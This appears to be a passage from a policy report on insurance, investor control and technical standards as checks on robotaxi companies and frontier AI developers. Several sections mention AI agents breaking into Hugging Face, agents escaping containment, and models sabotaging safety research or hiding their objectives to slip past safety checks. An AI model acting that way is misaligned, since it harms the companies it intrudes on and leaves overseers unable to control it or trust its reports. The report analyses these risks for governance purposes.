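The starting point for a premium is the expected cost of claims, which is the number of claims per mile, times the miles driven, times the average cost of a claim. Suppose a robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year, a property claim costs $6,000 on average and an injury claim costs $25,000. Using the claim rates from the second study:

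| | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Property claims per million miles | 3.08 | 0.36 |
| Injury claims per million miles | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Yearly cost of property claims | $1,110 | $128 |
| Yearly cost of injury claims | $1,542 | $119 |
| Total per car | about $2,650 | about $250 |

The insurer then adds an amount for expenses, profit and the chance that its estimate is wrong. If claims take up 65% of the premium, the prices come to about $4,080 and $380.

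At the top of the 95% range for Waymo's injury rate, the study would have included about seven injury claims instead of two. The expected cost would rise from $250 to about $560 per car, which is still roughly a fifth of the human figure.

A rare large payment is a bigger problem. One $10 million settlement, similar to the one Cruise reportedly paid, would add almost $24,000 per car per year if the insurer spread it over 25.3 million miles. To manage this risk, insurers limit how much a policy pays and use data on severe injuries from many other vehicles.

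The price of insurance is also a fairly weak lever on a rich company. The difference in expected claims is about $2,400 a year per car, or $9 million for the 3,791 vehicles in Waymo's May recall. That saving would matter a great deal to a small operator, but Waymo belongs to Alphabet and is probably much more worried about California's freeway ban.

### Insurers retreat from AI

Insurers have no comparable claims record for AI models. Most businesses that use AI have relied on policies written for other purposes, such as general liability for injuries and damage, or errors and omissions cover for professional mistakes. Trout found in 2025 that brokers expected these policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots.

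That is changing. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard exclusions for generative AI from ISO, an organisation whose policy wording American insurers widely use:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
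- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with a company's products and finished work.

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes put him in hospital. If the shop's policy contained the first exclusion, the shop would probably have to pay the claim itself.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely insurers applied them until policies came up for renewal. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies had not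 bought AI-specific policies and that many had lost AI cover without knowing it. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers, so she has an interest in drawing attention to the gap.

Many other policies don't mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Courts tend to resolve ambiguous wording in the customer's favour, as Trout points out, so insurers have a good reason to write explicit exclusions.

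Excluding AI losses from a policy does little for safety, because the insurer then has no reason to ask how its customer uses AI. It would also defeat a rule like Britain's, which depends on an insurer paying first. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) makes the commercial case for reversing insurers' retreat and proposes four policy changes to build a market for AI insurance.

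Businesses without insurance may turn to the developer for cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in its October prospectus. These are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. They could be better for safety than a customer's own policy because the developer, unlike the customer, can change the model.

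### What cover frontier developers have

OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times story cited by Insurance Journal. Another source said the figure was much lower, and everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of potential losses from lawsuits. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the market did not have "enough capacity" for model providers. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had discussed using investors' money to set up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures.

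Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and it is unclear how much the company is paying itself, according to EconoFact. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warns there that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

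This is partly the standard caution of a company selling shares, but the numbers support it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has $131 billion on hand. A policy the size of OpenAI's reported cover would add about 0.2% to that. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies in any industry have no more than $20 billion of cover in total. He also thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which account for many of the worst scenarios.

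The largest developers can pay for moderate losses themselves, and insurers couldn't pay for the most extreme ones. The better reason to make developers buy insurance is that an outside insurer would have money at stake and a right to inspect the developer.

### Policies that depend on an audit

A few specialists inspect AI systems before insuring them. Armilla, which began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a system's performance and can pay if it later falls well below the assessed level. For example, a customer might claim if a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time dropped to 85%. Trout's employer audits AI agents against its own standard before offering cover.

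Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in text that a model will read. AI insurers will need new checklists, though. According to Hinton's article, standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents.

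Most of these policies cover businesses that use AI, and their limits are small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. A hospital's insurer could require a nurse to approve every appointment cancellation, but it would have no right to see how the developer trained the underlying model.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

In the early days of nuclear power, insurers offered no cover for power plants. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the result as strict liability for reactor operators combined with private and public insurance, with the federal government as a backstop. The cover now works in layers:

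1. The operator buys about $500 million of insurance for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
3. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

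American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium based on the results. The second layer also gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

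*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, so insurers could concentrate their money on one policy instead of spreading it across the developer and others, such as a software firm or a hospital. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

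His 2025 article proposes requiring only the few leading developers to buy cover, with a minimum of $2 billion each. The policy couldn't exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures, and a developer couldn't use a captive insurer, which would have little independence from the developer that owned it. He expects that requiring many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover each, with exclusions and captives allowed, would achieve very little.

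The cover Trout wants isn't on sale. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, but he expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force insurance companies into a joint pool if the developers refused. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford.

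No government has adopted the idea for AI, and neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires developers to carry insurance. There are several objections to it:

- **The cap.** *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the nuclear cap limits what the industry pays without limiting the harm. With a $200 billion cap and $1 trillion of damage, victims or taxpayers would bear $800 billion. Trout replies that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, usually at a lower figure.
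- **The number of companies.** To raise $15 billion after an accident, eight developers would have to pay almost $1.9 billion each, and smaller ones might not manage it.
- **The trigger.** *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. An insurer and a developer could argue for years about whether the Hugging Face intrusion "easily could have" been a catastrophe.
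- **The mutual.** Its owners would be fierce competitors with secrets to protect, and they might all prefer to play down a danger that their models share.
- **Public regulation.** Governments might rely on the insurer and never build up expertise of their own. Trout takes this seriously, but argues that private insurers can also try out rules that governments later adopt.

The hardest objection is that nobody knows what to charge.

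### The premium for a rare catastrophe

The robotaxi formula still applies. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of cover, about the most that any company could buy, and a catastrophe would use up all of it. The expected yearly cost of claims is the chance of a catastrophe in that year times $20 billion:

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Expected yearly cost of claims |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million |
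| 1 in 1,000 | $20 million |
| 1 in 100 | $200 million |

Informed people could defend any of these probabilities, so the answer varies by a factor of 100. For Waymo, uncertainty about injury claims changed the answer by a factor of about two.

Waiting for more data won't help insurers much. By the reasoning used for crash-free miles, showing that a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years of operation without one. Eight developers operating at the same time would take 375 years to reach that total, and their models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

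The prices that insurers mentioned to Trout reflect this. If an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout only covered expected claims, it would imply a full payout every 10 to 17 years. Insurers are probably charging mostly for their uncertainty about the risk and for the money they would have to keep in reserve, and don't necessarily think catastrophes are that likely.

This weakens the price as an incentive to improve safety. A developer that cut its yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would reduce the expected claims on a $2 billion policy from $2 million to $1 million. It might still pay $200 million for the policy, because the insurer would have no good way to confirm the improvement.

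Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to price the difference in risk between one developer's technology and another's. He argues that even a crude premium, based on something like the scale of a company's operations, would discourage developers from deploying models too fast. An insurer could also demand specific precautions without knowing the exact risk. His case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought about, such as reactor accidents, and badly with those they haven't, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. He adds that governments didn't foresee the attacks either.

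### One failure, many claims

Car insurance works partly because crashes are mostly independent. AI cover may not have this advantage, since thousands of businesses can depend on the same model.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses policies that each cover up to $10 million, and each business has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 a year, costing $100 million, and there is less than a 0.2% chance of more than 20. It could operate fairly safely with $200 million available. If all the businesses use one model that fails everywhere at once, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but each year has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000 claims totaling $10 billion.

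The insurer must keep that $10 billion available every year. If premiums cover the average claims and investors want a 10% return on the rest of the money, the premium per business is about $110,000 in the independent case and $1.09 million in the other. The second premium is almost 11% of the maximum payout, even though the average loss is the same in both cases.

Robotaxis also share software, so their crashes are not completely independent. But a flaw in driving software usually shows up in one place at a time, and Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day one of its cars drove into floodwater. A prompt that defeats an AI model's safeguards could be used against thousands of businesses within hours. An insurer could reduce this risk by limiting how many of its customers rely on any one model, but with only five to eight frontier developers, it could not spread the risk very far.

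## Investors: GM's exit from Cruise and the funding of AI laboratories

Even a company rich enough to go without insurance can't operate for long without money. Investors can refuse to provide it, or use their board seats to replace the managers. Securities law also requires publicly traded companies to disclose important risks, and their shareholders can put proposals to a vote or sue over false statements. General Motors (GM) used its money and control to reorganise its robotaxi company, Cruise, and then to close the business. Most investors in frontier AI developers have far less control, and they kept investing in 2026.

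### How GM used its control

GM owned about 90% of Cruise, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, so it hardly needed the other shareholders' agreement. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company changed in stages:

- In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive and co-founder, Kyle Vogt, resigned. GM's general counsel became one of two co-presidents.
- In December, Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff.
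- In January 2024, Cruise published the findings of the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and GM said it would cut about $1 billion from Cruise's spending that year.
- In June, GM gave Cruise another $850 million and a new chief executive.
- In December 2024, GM stopped funding robotaxis and moved the engineers to driver assistance.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 200,000 documents and blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive officials. An owner with 90% of the shares can insist on a review this thorough. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion within limits set by OpenAI.

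### Was it the crash?

In its announcement, GM blamed its exit on the time and money needed to expand the business and on "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Electronics360's *GM scuttles tumultuous robotaxi business* (2024) cites both the lack of profit and safety concerns after the crash.

GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts the investment at only $2.4 billion, though the two figures probably measure different things. It also reports that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion on revenue of less than $500 million, which is a loss of over $20 for every dollar of revenue. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no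 longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. That is about $2.7 million a day, which is more than the total government penalties Cruise paid.

Another robotaxi company, Argo AI, closed without a comparable safety scandal. Its main backers, Ford and Volkswagen, stopped funding it in October 2022, after it failed to attract new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Ford then hired several hundred former Argo employees to work on driver assistance, much as GM did with Cruise's engineers two years later.

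GM might have given up on robotaxis even without the crash, but the crash probably brought the decision forward. Before it, Cruise was expanding into new cities, and GM had told investors that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. A year later, Cruise still had no driverless service, while Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week and had just raised $5.6 billion. The competition that GM cited in December 2024 was therefore partly a result of the crash. GM put $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, which suggests that it hadn't decided to leave when it first saw the damage.

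### Who has the votes

Nobody outside Anthropic has the power that GM had over Cruise. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) beforehand, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
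|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

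*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells public investors in its filing that they generally can't affect the result of a vote. But if a majority of the founders can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose those votes once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

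Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The trust is meant to protect that balance. Unlike investors, its trustees have no financial interest in the company's performance.

Their power has limits, though. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust chooses three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with management would have to go through the effort of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can also dissolve the trust, according to NPR's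 *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Founders hold about half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg alone controls a majority at Meta. Investors have had little financial reason to object to this control. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class had trailed by 2.4 points.

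OpenAI is structured differently, with a nonprofit foundation that appoints the board, but its investors can still have influence without votes. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board never showed that the dispute was about a particular safety failure, so this wasn't simply a contest between safety and profit. But the investors' influence helped to defeat the board that was meant to put the mission first.

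### Money and computing power

Cruise couldn't have lasted long without GM. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and even before its IPO it didn't depend on any one investor. Mowshowitz notes that its operations were already bringing in cash. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, and NPR reports that a private sale of shares raised another $26 billion. An investor who refused to buy shares on safety grounds would have made little difference, because others were eager to buy them.

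Mowshowitz also estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash before the IPO. Most of that money has to come from future customers or investors, so the company is under pressure to keep growing even if no investor asks it to hurry. A developer with smaller commitments could afford a longer pause.

### What Anthropic told investors

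Anthropic devotes about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages to risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Along with competition and regulation, these include:

- "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI;
- models that undermine the company's own safety research or introduce flaws into future models, since they now do much of its coding and a growing part of its research;
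- models that have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are.

The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that models might develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

These are remarkable statements for a company to make to prospective shareholders. Since 2018, Alphabet and Microsoft have given investors a much milder warning that AI could cause ethical and legal problems and damage the companies' reputations. The statement about hidden objectives is also public, whereas California would keep an incident report on the same subject confidential.

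Still, the filing exists to inform investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

After an IPO, a company must keep disclosing material information, meaning information important to a reasonable investor. This test can miss serious safety failures. If one of Anthropic's agents broke into another company and caused $5 million of damage, that would equal 0.03% of the $16.8 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The incident might not be material on financial grounds, though the effect on Anthropic's reputation could make it so. Listed companies must also disclose material cyber incidents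 within four business days of judging them material, but this rule covers harm to their own systems and data. It therefore fits Hugging Face's position in July better than OpenAI's, though neither company was listed.

### Proposals and lawsuits

Shareholders can ask a company to report on a danger or change a policy. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Such proposals usually don't bind the board even if they pass, but a large vote can embarrass it. At Anthropic, the founders have 50.1% of the votes, so they could defeat a proposal that every other voting shareholder supported.

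Lawsuits are more promising, because their outcome doesn't depend on who holds the most votes. If an IPO's registration statement contains a material falsehood or omission, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Suppose such an omission was revealed and Anthropic's shares fell to 20% below the IPO price as a result. Buyers of $81.3 billion of shares could then claim up to about $16 billion, roughly 16,000 times the maximum penalty California can impose for one violation of SB 53.

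This gives companies a reason to publish long lists of things that might go wrong. But a warning offers less protection once the thing it warns of has happened. In 2018, Google found that a bug had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept describing such problems to investors only as future possibilities. Shareholders sued, an appeals court let part of the case proceed, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. By the same reasoning, a publicly traded AI developer would take a legal risk if it told investors only that its agents might escape its control when they already had.

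Investors have also sued companies that develop automated driving. TuSimple, which worked on self-driving trucks, agreed in 2024 to pay $189 million to shareholders who accused it of, among other things, overstating the safety of its technology. That is about 90 times what Cruise paid in government penalties. But the same year, a federal judge dismissed a suit in which shareholders accused Tesla of exaggerating what Autopilot could do.

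Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the public interest. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million worth was about 20,600 shares. But directors have broad discretion over the balance, and people who own no shares can't bring this kind of suit.

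### Did investors react in 2026?

Anthropic's expected valuation fell that autumn, though it isn't clear why. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that investors projected $2 trillion in August but only $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion by late October. The July intrusion at Hugging Face and the three similar cases that Anthropic had disclosed can't easily explain the drop, since they were already widely known by August.

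September fits the timing better. That month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in its alignment tests. But Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's standards. He blames unpopular models, problems with data retention and stronger competition from OpenAI. Judging by prediction markets, he thinks the revenue news reduced Anthropic's value by only about 4%, so most of the 12% to 25% fall must have had other causes, which may include safety.

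Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November despite their concerns in October. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83 and that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. They closed at just over $97, on a day when US share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The warning of existential risk had already appeared in the filing and the newspapers.

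OpenAI had no public share price to watch, but it postponed its IPO. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and called it an "ill-advised moment", citing the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). This is the clearest sign that year of safety concerns affecting a laboratory's finances, although it was management's choice rather than a refusal by investors. The delay also spared OpenAI from publishing a long account of its risks.

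### Discipline or speed?

Gadinis thinks the stock market can make AI companies more careful. He expects a listed developer to disclose much more than a private one, partly because the law requires it and partly because investors will keep asking questions. He thinks that incentive could be as powerful as Anthropic's trust.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, worries about the opposite effect. He told NPR that if Anthropic delayed a model for extra tests and lost revenue, the share price would react and investors would have reason to press the company. NPR estimates that Anthropic's employees hold $232 billion of its equity, so a 10% fall would cost them about $23 billion. The founders can ignore public shareholders' votes, but they and their staff will still notice the share price. Tallarita also points out that founders and employees could act together to neutralise the trust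 in a dispute over whether a model was safe.

Some evidence suggests that investors don't mind weaker safety commitments. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, follows changes to Anthropic's safety framework. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development under certain conditions and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Nine months later, the company was worth about four times as much. This suggests that a low safety grade didn't stop Anthropic from raising money, but it doesn't prove that investors liked the changes, because revenue was also growing very quickly.

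On the day of the IPO, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business pressure. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI can take over more of the work of improving AI. A shareholder who believed this would want the company to go faster.

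Both effects can be real, because they apply to different problems. Investors will punish a failure if they expect it to drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, but they have much less reason to punish one that harms other people and not the company.

### When somebody else pays

Without permits, Cruise couldn't collect fares, but it still had to pay its engineers and maintain its robotaxis. Cruise had never earned much from fares, so losing them hurt GM less than losing the year in which Cruise might have caught up with Waymo.

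The intrusion at Hugging Face had no such effect on OpenAI. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in, while OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, but did so voluntarily. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing in the quarter when it disclosed its own cases.

Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue could prevent such intrusions by delaying a model for 60 days, and the model would have increased revenue by 10%. The delay would cost the developer about $1.1 billion in sales. If each intrusion cost its victim $5 million, that money would cover the losses from more than 200 intrusions. An investor who cared only about returns would therefore oppose the delay, even if the developer had to compensate every victim.

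This changes if an incident can stop the developer from selling its product. Schools or hospitals might cancel their contracts, or a government might order a model off the market, as the European Commission already can. AB 1 would give California emergency powers to contain an incident. A long halt to a developer's work could cost its investors as much as the loss of Cruise's permits cost GM. Investors would then have a financial reason to ask how well the company contains its agents before one escapes.

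## Standards bodies: SOTIF and UL 4600 beside ISO/IEC 42001

An investor who asks how well a developer contains its agents needs something to compare the answer with. In many industries, they can use a technical standard, which is a way of doing a job that engineers have agreed on and a standards body has published. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. Automated driving has several such standards. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI, and there is no recognised standard for showing that a frontier model is safe.

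### One pedestrian, three standards

Suppose a robotaxi turns into low winter sun and doesn't brake for a woman stepping off the kerb ahead. SOTIF, UL 4600 and ISO/IEC 42001 each help engineers prevent this in a different way.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. For example, a memory fault might freeze the camera image for a second, so the software keeps using an image of an empty road. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, and D requires the strictest development and testing. A driverless car's failure to brake for a pedestrian would normally be rated D, because the injury could be fatal, the situation is common, and nobody is at the wheel.

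At level D, the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. If the 3,791 robotaxis in Waymo's May recall each drove 4,000 hours a year and just met the target, the fleet would have about one such failure every six or seven years. Software errors aren't random, so ISO 26262 prescribes methods for avoiding them rather than setting a target failure rate.

But the camera may be working perfectly when glare washes out part of the image and the software mistakes the woman for a lamp post. Nothing has malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 doesn't apply. ISO (2019) addressed this gap with an interim specification, which became a full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022. Engineers call it SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". ISO (2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the engineers specified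 the wrong behaviour or the system can't perform well enough. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* calls SOTIF a necessary extension of ISO 26262, because automated vehicles understand their surroundings through a complex interaction of sensors and software.

Under SOTIF, engineers look for triggering conditions that expose a weakness in the sensors or the planning software, and judge whether the car's response is acceptable. For example, the trigger might be a sun less than ten degrees above the horizon, straight ahead, on a wet road. The engineers could add lidar, which supplies its own light, make the car slow down in glare, or remove some streets from the car's operational design domain at certain hours. They must also use simulation and road testing to search for triggers that nobody has thought of.

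These weaknesses can matter much more than broken parts. Suppose each of the 3,791 cars meets ten pedestrians a day in strong glare, and the camera system misses one in 100,000. The fleet would miss about 138 pedestrians a year, roughly 900 times the number of hardware failures in the earlier example. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in glare, fog or dust with the company's driver assistance engaged.

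UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle that no human supervises. The third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Much of the standard consists of prompts, or lists of things the safety case should consider. It sets no pass mark or benchmark for road tests, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. Under the scope text reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to the lists.

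In the case of the woman in low sun, a company might argue that lidar catches the people the camera misses. If lidar misses one in 1,000 of them, the fleet's 138 misses a year fall to about 0.14. This assumes the two sensors fail independently. If 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes lidar fail, such as a van half hiding the person, the fleet would still miss about 1.5 people a year, about ten times as many. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence of independence. UL 4600 also covers safety performance indicators, which could include how often lidar detects someone the camera has missed. If results from real roads contradict the argument, the company has to revise it.

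Two newer documents add detail. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI inside vehicles, including whether the training data contain enough examples of a given situation. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing a complete automated driving system. Both are interim documents, which need less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

NHTSA doesn't require manufacturers to follow any of these documents, but ignoring them can make it harder to get approval from other regulators. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the forerunner of SOTIF, so a manufacturer seeking type approval can expect questions about both. California's DMV requires a safety case for a permit, and a company that follows UL 4600 has already done much of the work of preparing one.

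Contracts extend a standard to companies that no regulator deals with directly. A carmaker can require its brake controller supplier to meet ISO 26262 at level D and hand over the evidence. The supplier then has to ask the same of the company that makes its chips. An insurer can also make compliance a condition of cover.

Courts use standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Meeting industry standards helped Tesla avoid punitive damages in an earlier Autopilot case. But a company that complies can still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

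A frontier developer faces less of this pressure because it has no customer in a carmaker's position to demand compliance, and a court would have few technical standards for judging its tests.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, the policies and processes companies use to control their AI work. The standard requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. A companion document, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risks. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* recommends using this guidance to design the risk process inside ISO/IEC 42001.

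ISO doesn't inspect anybody. A company that wants a certificate hires a private certification body, which audits it in two stages:

1. The auditor reads the policies and checks that the management system is ready for a full audit. This typically takes one or two days, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*.
2. The auditor interviews staff, watches processes at work and collects evidence that the company does what its policies require.

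A company's own risk and impact assessments help determine which ISO/IEC 42001 controls it applies, as Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. If a developer's risk assessment doesn't mention agents escaping from a test, the auditor might spend little time on test environments. A good auditor could challenge the omission, but only if they knew about the danger.

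A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) lists audit time, later surveillance visits, and the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate among its subjects. The rules should make it harder for a certifier to win business by offering a quick and easy audit, though certifiers still depend on fees from the companies they audit.

### Certified companies and uncertified models

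Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to the think tank CEPA. What they cover varies:

- Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. The certifier was a company called Schellman.
- OpenAI's covers its consumer and business AI products and models, according to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*.
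- Manfra (2024) announced one for the management system of Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other companies.
- Microsoft names two products, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- IBM names its Granite language models.

Even the certificates that name a model cover how a company manages it. An auditor can confirm that IBM has a process for testing Granite without setting a score that Granite must reach. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that a single department can be certified. A new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that it has suitable procedures. The consortium also notes that no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep a model's performance consistent through retraining, which frontier developers do routinely.

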